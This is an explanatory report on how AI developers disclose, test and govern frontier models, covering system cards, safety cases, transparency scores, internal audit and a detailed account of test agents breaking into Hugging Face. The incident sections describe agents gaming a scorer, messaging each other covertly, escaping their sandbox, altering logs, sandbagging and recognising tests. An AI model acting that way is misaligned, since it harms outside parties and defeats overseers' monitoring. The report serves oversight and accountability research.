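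System cards sometimes contain mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both log the changes they make after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. It also updated several alignment tests, so the card now gives two figures for how often the previous model tried to get around an automatic refusal, 5% in the main text and 7.3% in an appendix. Earlier that month it had removed a chart "to reduce confusion". Anthropic changed the Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it, removing a quotation that came from a different model and revising its account of an outside group's findings to match the group's latest report.

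Companies deserve credit for keeping these logs when they could have quietly replaced the file. But a log contains only the errors that somebody found. Outsiders could have caught the HealthBench mistake by running the test themselves, and the outside group could compare Anthropic's summary with its own report, but nobody outside OpenAI could make a similar check on the coding tasks.

### Late and missing documents

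Developers have released some models without a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card some weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental.

OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable, because a model less capable than those already on sale probably adds little danger. Google's is less convincing, because the public could already use the model and any risks it had did not depend on its label. Each company chose the category that excused it from publishing on time.

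Developers can also publish a document after making the decision it is meant to support. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its own framework called for a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic said it would publish the report shortly after launch, so customers were using the model before outsiders could read the argument that it was safe.

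### How a safety case works, and how it fails

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method was first formalised in the UK and has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers begin a safety case when they start work on a system and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas an AI company usually writes a system card for a launch.

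A safety case has a claim, an argument for the claim, evidence for the argument, and assumptions that the evidence does not test. A made-up company might write this one for its chatbot:

- Claim: the chatbot will give fewer than 10 useful answers a year to people who want to make a biological weapon.
- Argument: a filter stops most dangerous requests, and the model refuses most of those that get past it.
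- Evidence: the company expects 10,000 dangerous requests a year. In tests, the filter stopped 99% of them and the model refused 95% of those that reached it.
- Assumptions: every request goes through the filter, and real requests resemble the ones in the tests.

The expected number of dangerous answers is 10,000 × 1% × 5% = 5, so the claim holds.

Now suppose that a tenth of the requests arrive through a service that the engineers forgot to connect to the filter. The other 9,000 requests produce 9,000 × 1% × 5% = 4.5 dangerous answers. The only safeguard on the 1,000 unfiltered requests is the model's own refusals, so they produce 1,000 × 5% = 50. The total is about 55, eleven times the estimate, so the claim is false. The test results are all still correct, so a reviewer who repeated the tests would find nothing wrong.

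Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not run on exchanges with contractors until April 2026. This gap was probably less dangerous than it would have been in a public product, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But it lasted eleven months, and Anthropic published a risk report in the middle of that period. The company disclosed the problem itself in its next report, in August.

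A developer can also argue that its model lacks the ability to cause the harm, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument. OpenAI made this argument about Astra's biology capabilities. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests, so OpenAI kept the safeguards for the High level. Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, so there OpenAI had to base its argument on its safeguards instead.

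An inability argument assumes that the tests would have revealed the ability, but in the same card OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform. It had no sign that Astra had done so on the biology tests. OpenAI also set the thresholds itself, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult. Readers who disagree with a threshold can at least see the score and draw a different conclusion.

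Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most elaborate public argument of this kind. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic then lists limitations, beginning with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. This layout makes it easy to see which claim would fail if the company were wrong.

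*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide, notes that Anthropic set out the report's other arguments, about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons, less formally. The contractor problem belonged to the weapons section, where readers had fewer explicit premises to question.

Writing the premises down doesn't ensure that anyone will question them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A company writing its own safety case faces the same temptation and may leave out the assumptions it would rather not examine.

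### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a study led by Stanford University, is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. The researchers scored one flagship model from each of 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports about their own models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

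The average score was 40. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored lowest, with 14 each. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of scores, at around 75, 35 and 15. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happened after release.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in measurement, because in 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The added companies cannot account for those drops, but the new indicators might account for part of them. The evidence that disclosure is low is therefore stronger than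 the evidence that it has declined.

Stanford HAI attributes the large differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. This may be partly because business customers can ask for such information before they buy.

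The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing a bad practice. It covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and not the much longer documents of late 2026. Those documents would not necessarily score well. The Astra card, for example, contains a great deal about testing but almost nothing about training data and computing power, the topics on which companies in the index disclosed least.

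A common format would make developers' disclosures easier to compare. O'Reilly (2023), in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, argued that AI needs an equivalent of accounting standards, because financial regulators could not do their work if every company reported in its own way. He wanted regulators to start with the measures developers already use, then require all developers to report them regularly.

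AI tests, however, go out of date faster than accounting measures. In the Astra card alone, OpenAI retired several cyber and biology tests, some because models had become too good at them for the scores to be useful. O'Reilly proposed a process for updating the measures, but it would have to update them almost as often as new models are released. Facts such as the amount of computing power used in training would be easier to standardise, because they don't go out of date.

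### Models the public has not heard of

A company's staff may use a model for some time before the company publishes its system card. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, without regulators knowing. An internal model can be more dangerous than a public one in some respects, because it may have access to the company's code and computers and may run with fewer restrictions.

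OpenAI devoted a short section of the Astra card to internal use. It described encryption of the model's files, monitoring that can alert a human to stop the model's work, and an initial period of restricted access. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, which means some work had been running without them. The section doesn't include the date staff began using Astra or the number of users. If OpenAI had decided not to release the model, it would have had no launch to write a card for.

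Regular reports can fill some of this gap. In August Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The Next Web adds that the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that includes unreleased models. But the August report covered only the period up to 15 July, and much could have changed inside the company by the time it was published.

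Accidents inside a company raise the same difficulty. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments, the US congressman Greg Casar asked for details. In *Anthropic follow up letter*, his office complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether the three incidents found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. By September, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which models reached the open internet. The larger search is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows that the public count depended on how thoroughly the company searched.

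### Who decides what to leave out

The best reason for secrecy is that some information would help people do harm. If OpenAI had named the browser that Astra broke into, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws before the browser's makers fixed them. Once the flaws are fixed, OpenAI could name the browser. But its scenarios for biological attacks could remain dangerous indefinitely, and details of its safeguards help attackers for as long as the company uses those safeguards.

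The need to protect trade secrets is harder to assess. A developer that publishes its training methods gives them to its rivals and may not recover all the money it spent discovering them. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and probably has less to lose.

Anthropic said in its *2025 pilot risk report* that it had removed commercially sensitive text where the harm from revealing it was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Weighing harm against benefit is sensible, but the company is comparing its own losses with other people's benefit. It could also use this reason to hide something merely embarrassing, and readers who see only the redaction could not tell.

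Anthropic has partly answered this objection by giving METR, the nonprofit evaluator, all the text it had removed from the pilot report and asking whether the removals were appropriate. For the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that the public did not, along with a draft of an internal review. METR tried to mark where the conclusions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) depended on evidence that was not public.

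Having outsiders review a company's internal report is a useful check on redactions, but it cannot reveal what the company never wrote down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, praised the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for volunteering alarming information, but only on the presumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

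A compromise is to give an auditor or regulator the full information and the public a shorter account. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement in October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety and had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This access may let evaluators look for problems that the company left out of its own report, which Jurkovic and colleagues could not do.

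The middle course suits dangerous or commercially valuable information that only an expert could use to judge safety, such as the details of an attack or the amount of computing power in a training run. It is a poor substitute for telling the public that an accident happened or that a filter was off, because people need those facts to decide whether to trust the company. It also makes leaks more likely, because more people hold the secrets.

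Private disclosure also lasts only as long as the company is willing to continue it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A regulator with a legal right to the information would not have needed the company's agreement.

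## How a developer tests its own model for danger

Where no regulator can demand access to a model, the public depends mostly on the developer's own tests. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is a useful example. In 2026 the company applied it to a model that reached the framework's highest danger level, and one of OpenAI's hacking tests ended in a break-in at another firm.

### From a threat to a release decision

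OpenAI starts by naming the threats it will track: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve AI. Nobody can test directly whether a model will cause a disaster, so the company tests for an ability that the disaster would require, such as breaking into a protected computer network.

The developer then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, whether a model reaches a threshold depends heavily on which software the company counts as well defended and how often it thinks the model must succeed in attacking that software.

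Next, engineers choose tests that stand in for the ability. For example, OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). A computer can check a flag instantly, so the test is easy to score. Deciding how many flags would put a model at Critical is harder.

A model tested without enough tools or time will look safer than it is, so testers try to draw out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. In its ExploitGym tests, OpenAI switched off many of the protections that customers' models have and let some models reason for far longer than any customer's model can. Such tests are meant to show the most dangerous things a model could do, so they are a poor guide to how it behaves in an ordinary conversation.

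The company also has to test the safeguards by restoring them and measuring how much they help. OpenAI has found that a model's tendency to attack the computers around it during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. That is a big improvement, but the remaining attack rate depends on how often the unprotected model attacked. If it attacked in 10% of runs, a hundredfold cut would still leave attacks in one of every thousand runs.

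OpenAI's leaders then decide whether to release the model. They can argue that it falls below a threshold, as they did for GPT-6 Astra's biology skills, or that a model above the threshold has good enough safeguards, as they did for Astra's hacking skills.

Developers keep monitoring a model after testing it, because some behaviour appears only in use. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI used a new framework for reporting misalignment to disclose six more incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour, including systems hiding their errors.

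### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent chances to do something dangerous, and it never does. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The testers look for the failure rate at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the same shortcut works for any large number of trials without a failure. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 1% of the time. At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 daily failures.

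The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But 300 trials are too few to distinguish a very safe model from a moderately safe one:

| True failure rate | Chance that all 300 trials are clean | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |

To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A company might manage that with short questions that a computer can mark, but not with long simulated attacks. Whether it needs that many depends on the harm a failure could cause, since a single usable recipe for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, while even ten thousand rude replies a day would be a nuisance.

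The same arithmetic applies to tests that find only a few failures. With the clearer instructions in the British government's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs, a rate of 0.4% with an upper limit of about 1.3%. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks provided a much larger sample, with 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600. At that rate, a million such tasks a day would still produce roughly 630 serious flags.

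These calculations assume the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts run ten times each, and the model responds the same way each time it gets the same prompt, the testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Running more trials also can't show how often a model will fail in real use, because a failure rate applies only to the conditions in which testers measured it. Testers sample from situations they thought of, whereas an attacker searches for one that makes the model fail and may share it with thousands of others. Real users also connect models to software the testers never saw. Tests can overstate the danger too, since a model tested without its safeguards will usually fail more often than the product customers get.

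### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models. It ran many copies as agents, each working through a task by itself with software tools. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, also took part.

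Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) says that the immediate consequences were limited and that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

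The agents were trying to do well on the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied the incident at OpenAI's request and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

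Some experts object to calling this a model "going rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, said that the agent did what OpenAI asked and simply cheated. He has a point about the motive. It made little difference to Hugging Face, whose servers were the target, but it affects the repair. OpenAI's investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round broken or missing tools, so the company has to fix its training as well as its security.

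OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test did not need to stop.
- **4–8 July:** the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the people in charge did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.
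- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, and discovered on 20 July that its own models were to blame.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

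An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but knows it must improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation (杨, 2026). The employees are anonymous, but the Times saw the messages, and OpenAI's own investigators later found a gap in the same place.

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many of its main training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It also ran the tests without the filters and automatic reviews that protect its public products.

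OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the investigators had used hindsight to make their monitors better at catching exactly this kind of behaviour. An alert helps only if somebody stops the test, and nobody did in June.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. The company also separated its test computers more strictly from the internet and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

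After the most severe alerts, the company now also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI still decides which alerts count as severe. The new monitoring also works best when models write down what they are planning, and a week after describing these changes, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor.

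Other developers had similar accidents. Meta told a model to hack a made-up company inside a test environment, and the model broke into a real company whose website had the same name. Meta said that Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had wrongly given the model internet access, and Anthropic traced three break-ins by its own models to the same mistake (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing. Hiring a specialist did not protect either company, and the same kind of error affected both because they used the same contractor.

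### Why a dangerous model can pass

A test score can fall well short of what a model can do. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, more than a fifth of the test, though some of those tasks may have no solution. Yet agents taking that test found and combined previously unknown flaws in the real systems of two companies.

ExploitGym scores could also be too high. The agents found a way to produce flags without carrying out the attacks, and OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent got it. Without reading the transcripts, the testers could have credited the models with skills they never used.

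A model might also underperform on purpose, as Mythos Preview did in its prediction task. OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch Astra doing this. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the testers have another reason to think the model was trying.

Trials without a failure are weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises some of them as tests. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in 29% of transcripts. Suppose a model suspects a test in the same share of trials, that those trials are a random selection, and that the model behaves perfectly in all of them. Then only about 213 of 300 failure-free trials are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

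This correction is small, but a model probably suspects a test more often when the situation is far-fetched, as tests for the worst behaviour often are. If the model recognised nine in ten of those tests, only 30 of the 300 trials would be informative, and the limit would be about 10%.

The ExploitGym agents behaved worse because they knew about the test. Some found the published paper and code for ExploitGym, concluded that a correct flag would not be enough, and kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI wasn't using. They also worked on altering the records of their own actions. Testers can't correct for a model's awareness of a test simply by assuming that it will behave worse in real use.

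Even if Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is accurate, it doesn't show how far the model's skill extends beyond the test. The test is also now too easy to show whether the next model is better. A low score on a hard test gives a company some support for saying that a model is below a threshold, but a perfect score gives it none.

Developers respond by using harder tests, but nobody may know which of the hardest tasks are possible. That uncertainty contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and as they reasoned for longer, some tried riskier methods. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

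**Dangers that nobody thought to test.** ExploitGym measures whether a model can hack the software in front of it. After the incident, OpenAI wrote its first test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around ExploitGym. The agents' cooperation was an even bigger surprise. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and Forlini reports that 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing a single agent could not have revealed this cooperation.

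Estimating risk from clean results assumes that trials are independent, and the message board also broke that assumption. When agents can share what they find, one agent's discovery can lead to hundreds of failures, so a long run of clean trials is much less reassuring.

METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder. Good logs would help companies write tests for dangers they have already met and might reveal a pattern before it causes serious harm, but they would help less with entirely new dangers.

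### One company in every role

OpenAI sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it loses money if it has to delay a release. Each of these could be harmless alone, but together they mean that the people who judge an unclear result have a financial reason to find the model safe.

In late July, outside readers of the Preparedness Framework argued that the research model had already reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the model had operated independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about it.

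The answer matters because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI had tested this one with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. OpenAI can't know whether a model is Critical until it has tested it, but it could treat the model as Critical and secure the test accordingly until the results are in.

Complaints about pressure to finish testing quickly go back to at least 2024, when OpenAI reportedly limited safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to meet a launch date and sent out launch party invitations before the testing began. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post story, quotes an anonymous source as saying "We basically failed at the process".

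David Robinson made a similar complaint under his own name. He led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

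People who resign or talk to reporters are not a random sample of the staff, and their accounts don't show how often executives agreed to wait. But the complaints span two years and several models, and all concern the schedule, so they are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance.

A delay hurts the developer immediately, whereas a danger it misses may hurt outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in deciding how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI eventually suffered considerable harm too, through exposed secrets and paused research, but that harm could have affected its earlier decisions only if its executives had foreseen it.

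There is also evidence that a self-check can work against the company's commercial interest. In early August, OpenAI found that its next model's hacking ability had reached the Critical level, and slowed the model down. Weeks earlier, it had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Separate senior staff took over biology and cybersecurity, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks. The company denies disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

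The slowdown is evidence for the framework, since OpenAI applied its own threshold and accepted a delay. But it came just after a public embarrassment, when ignoring a Critical result would have been unusually hard to defend, so it doesn't show whether the company would have done the same in the spring.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Developers should still test their own models, despite these weaknesses. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind the incident, so an outside evaluator who tested only models due for launch would never have seen it. Developers can test a model during training, when they may be able to correct bad behavior before it reaches a product.

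Developers also have records that nobody else has. OpenAI's investigators reviewed a training run and found that models were increasingly probing their surroundings and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. METR and Redwood had to rely on the transcripts and staff conversations that OpenAI arranged. An outsider given the same records would still need time to learn how the company's systems work and which of thousands of odd events are harmless.

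Speed may be the developer's biggest advantage. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. A regulator who received a report a month later could investigate, but only someone watching at the time, with the power to stop the test, could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI also changed its monitoring rules and published a detailed account within about five weeks of discovering its role, much faster than most legislatures could have acted.

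These advantages help only if the company uses them. During the attack, OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, in which some of them wrote that they were probably acting without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI read it in time. Hugging Face had no access to the models or their reasoning, yet it detected the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI found out who was responsible.

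## Oversight inside the company

The OpenAI staff who traced June's security alert to the company's own agents also decided that the test could continue. That decision was wrong. People running a test to a deadline sometimes make such mistakes, and other industries expect this and pay someone else to check their decisions.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies commonly divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The people who do the work manage its risks from day to day. A separate group of risk specialists sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors, who take no part in either job, check whether both groups are doing theirs and report to the board of directors.

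In a hacking test like ExploitGym, the engineers would be responsible for keeping the agents off the internet. Risk specialists would decide how strong the barrier had to be and which alerts must stop a test. An internal auditor might pick twenty old alerts at random and check how the staff handled each one. If the staff had dismissed most of them without investigating, the auditor would tell the directors, even if none of the alerts had led to a break-in.

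The model depends on the auditor's loyalty to the board. The IIA (2022), the international body for internal auditors, wrote in a letter about the OECD's corporate governance principles that governance is incomplete without internal auditors who are "independent from management". It also complained that the draft principles often used "audit" to mean only external audit, although boards are responsible for internal audit too.

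In the Joint Commitment, the internal team that verifies controls is the closest thing to internal audit, but its task is narrower. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal auditors as evaluating whether a company's controls are both adequate and effective. The signatories asked their teams only to make sure that controls work as intended, not to assess whether a test is hard enough to be worth running.

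The signatories also want the team to make sure the problems it finds get fixed. This is ordinary audit work if it means checking later that the engineers made the repair, but if it means directing the repair, the team will end up auditing its own decisions. The Joint Commitment also does not stop a company from asking one team both to set the risk limits and to verify them, two jobs that the three lines model keeps separate.

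At a listed company, the board's audit committee monitors the performance of the internal auditors and the independence of the outside auditor, according to the *Audit Committee Guide* (2023) by the US law firm Wachtell Lipton. US law also requires the committee to give employees a confidential way to complain about the accounts, and lets it hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The Joint Commitment's signatories did not promise either of these to the board committees in their fourth layer.

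*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) argued that the three lines model could help AI companies find risks that nobody is covering. OpenAI had such a gap in July, when the people who restarted the tests did not understand what another team had seen in May. Both groups could have done their own jobs well and still left the gap, because nobody was responsible for connecting their work. Schuett concluded in 2023 that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. Their published safety frameworks still barely mention internal audit.

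### The first deadlines

The signatories set no dates in September, but on 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary.

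The team will therefore exist a month before the standards it has to check. That could be useful if its members point out vague rules before they take effect. But if they write the rules themselves, they will be poor judges of whether the rules are good enough.

The companies were more cautious about their boards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The report doesn't name a committee at any of the six companies. Some of them already have a board committee that could do the job, so the main question is what powers the directors will have.

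### What independence would take

The signatories did not define "independent". Desai (2026) criticises this in *Schellman CEO*: "Independence isn't something you simply declare". Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. The article is mainly about outside assessors, but the point is at least as important for people whose salaries come from the company they are checking.

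Whom the team reports to affects how much bad news reaches the board. If warnings have to pass through three managers, and each forwards four out of five, the board would hear about 51% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the losses would probably not be random, since a manager has most reason to hold back a warning that would delay a launch. A team that reports directly to the board committee avoids this problem.

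The team also needs a budget that the people it checks do not control. At an AI developer this includes computing power, because thorough tests use the same scarce chips the company needs to train models and serve customers. If the team has to ask the product group for chips, the product group effectively sets its budget. Tying the team's bonuses to launching on time would also weaken its independence.

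Access means being able to read raw transcripts, test unreleased models and question engineers without first asking their manager. In OpenAI's case, a reviewer who saw only a test summary would have seen scores but not the evidence of the break-in, which was in the transcripts and network records.

Banks offer a useful standard for protection from dismissal. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, covers the duties of boards and control staff in BIS's *Corporate governance* (2026). Its 2015 guidelines say that a bank should get its board's approval before removing its chief risk officer, should generally disclose the removal, and should discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A bank that follows these steps can still dismiss a bad risk officer.

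Meta has worked under a similar rule for privacy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company, then called Facebook, to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Only a supermajority of the board could remove the committee's members, and only the committee could remove the compliance officers who ran the privacy programme, so Zuckerberg could do neither alone. Meta could copy these terms for its AI safety team, although it accepted them for privacy as part of a settlement with the FTC.

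Someone at the company has to be able to stop a test or a release. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in about three days, and a board committee will seldom meet that quickly. A sensible division of authority would let risk specialists pause a test or a release immediately and let the committee settle any dispute about restarting it. Internal auditors should probably not have the power to pause, because they would then have to audit their own use of it.

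False alarms are the main drawback of letting a team pause work. A pause may leave expensive chips idle, and a team that stops work too often will lose the engineers' cooperation. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a reasonable compromise if the person applying it is not also responsible for meeting the deadline.

### What four of the companies already had

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published some account of who decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. These arrangements are the starting point for whatever the companies build under the Joint Commitment.

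| Company | Main safety role in management | Oversight by directors | Who could hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations | Safety and Security Committee | Management or the committee |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Full board | The chief executive and the officer |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council | Board of Alphabet, the parent company | The councils, for models that reached a capability threshold |
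| Meta | A leadership team that reviews risk assessments | Full board | The leadership team |

OpenAI's directors had the clearest power to hold back a release. In September 2024 the company announced that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was to sit on the board of the nonprofit parent but not on the board of the business. These arrangements are considerably stronger than anything in the Joint Commitment.

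A committee that can stop only releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it has no control over tests of a research model.

Anthropic put more of its independent oversight at the top of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. But under Anthropic's 2025 safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough, and had to share the decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models as well as anyone, but he both led the research and judged its risks, which the three lines model is meant to prevent.

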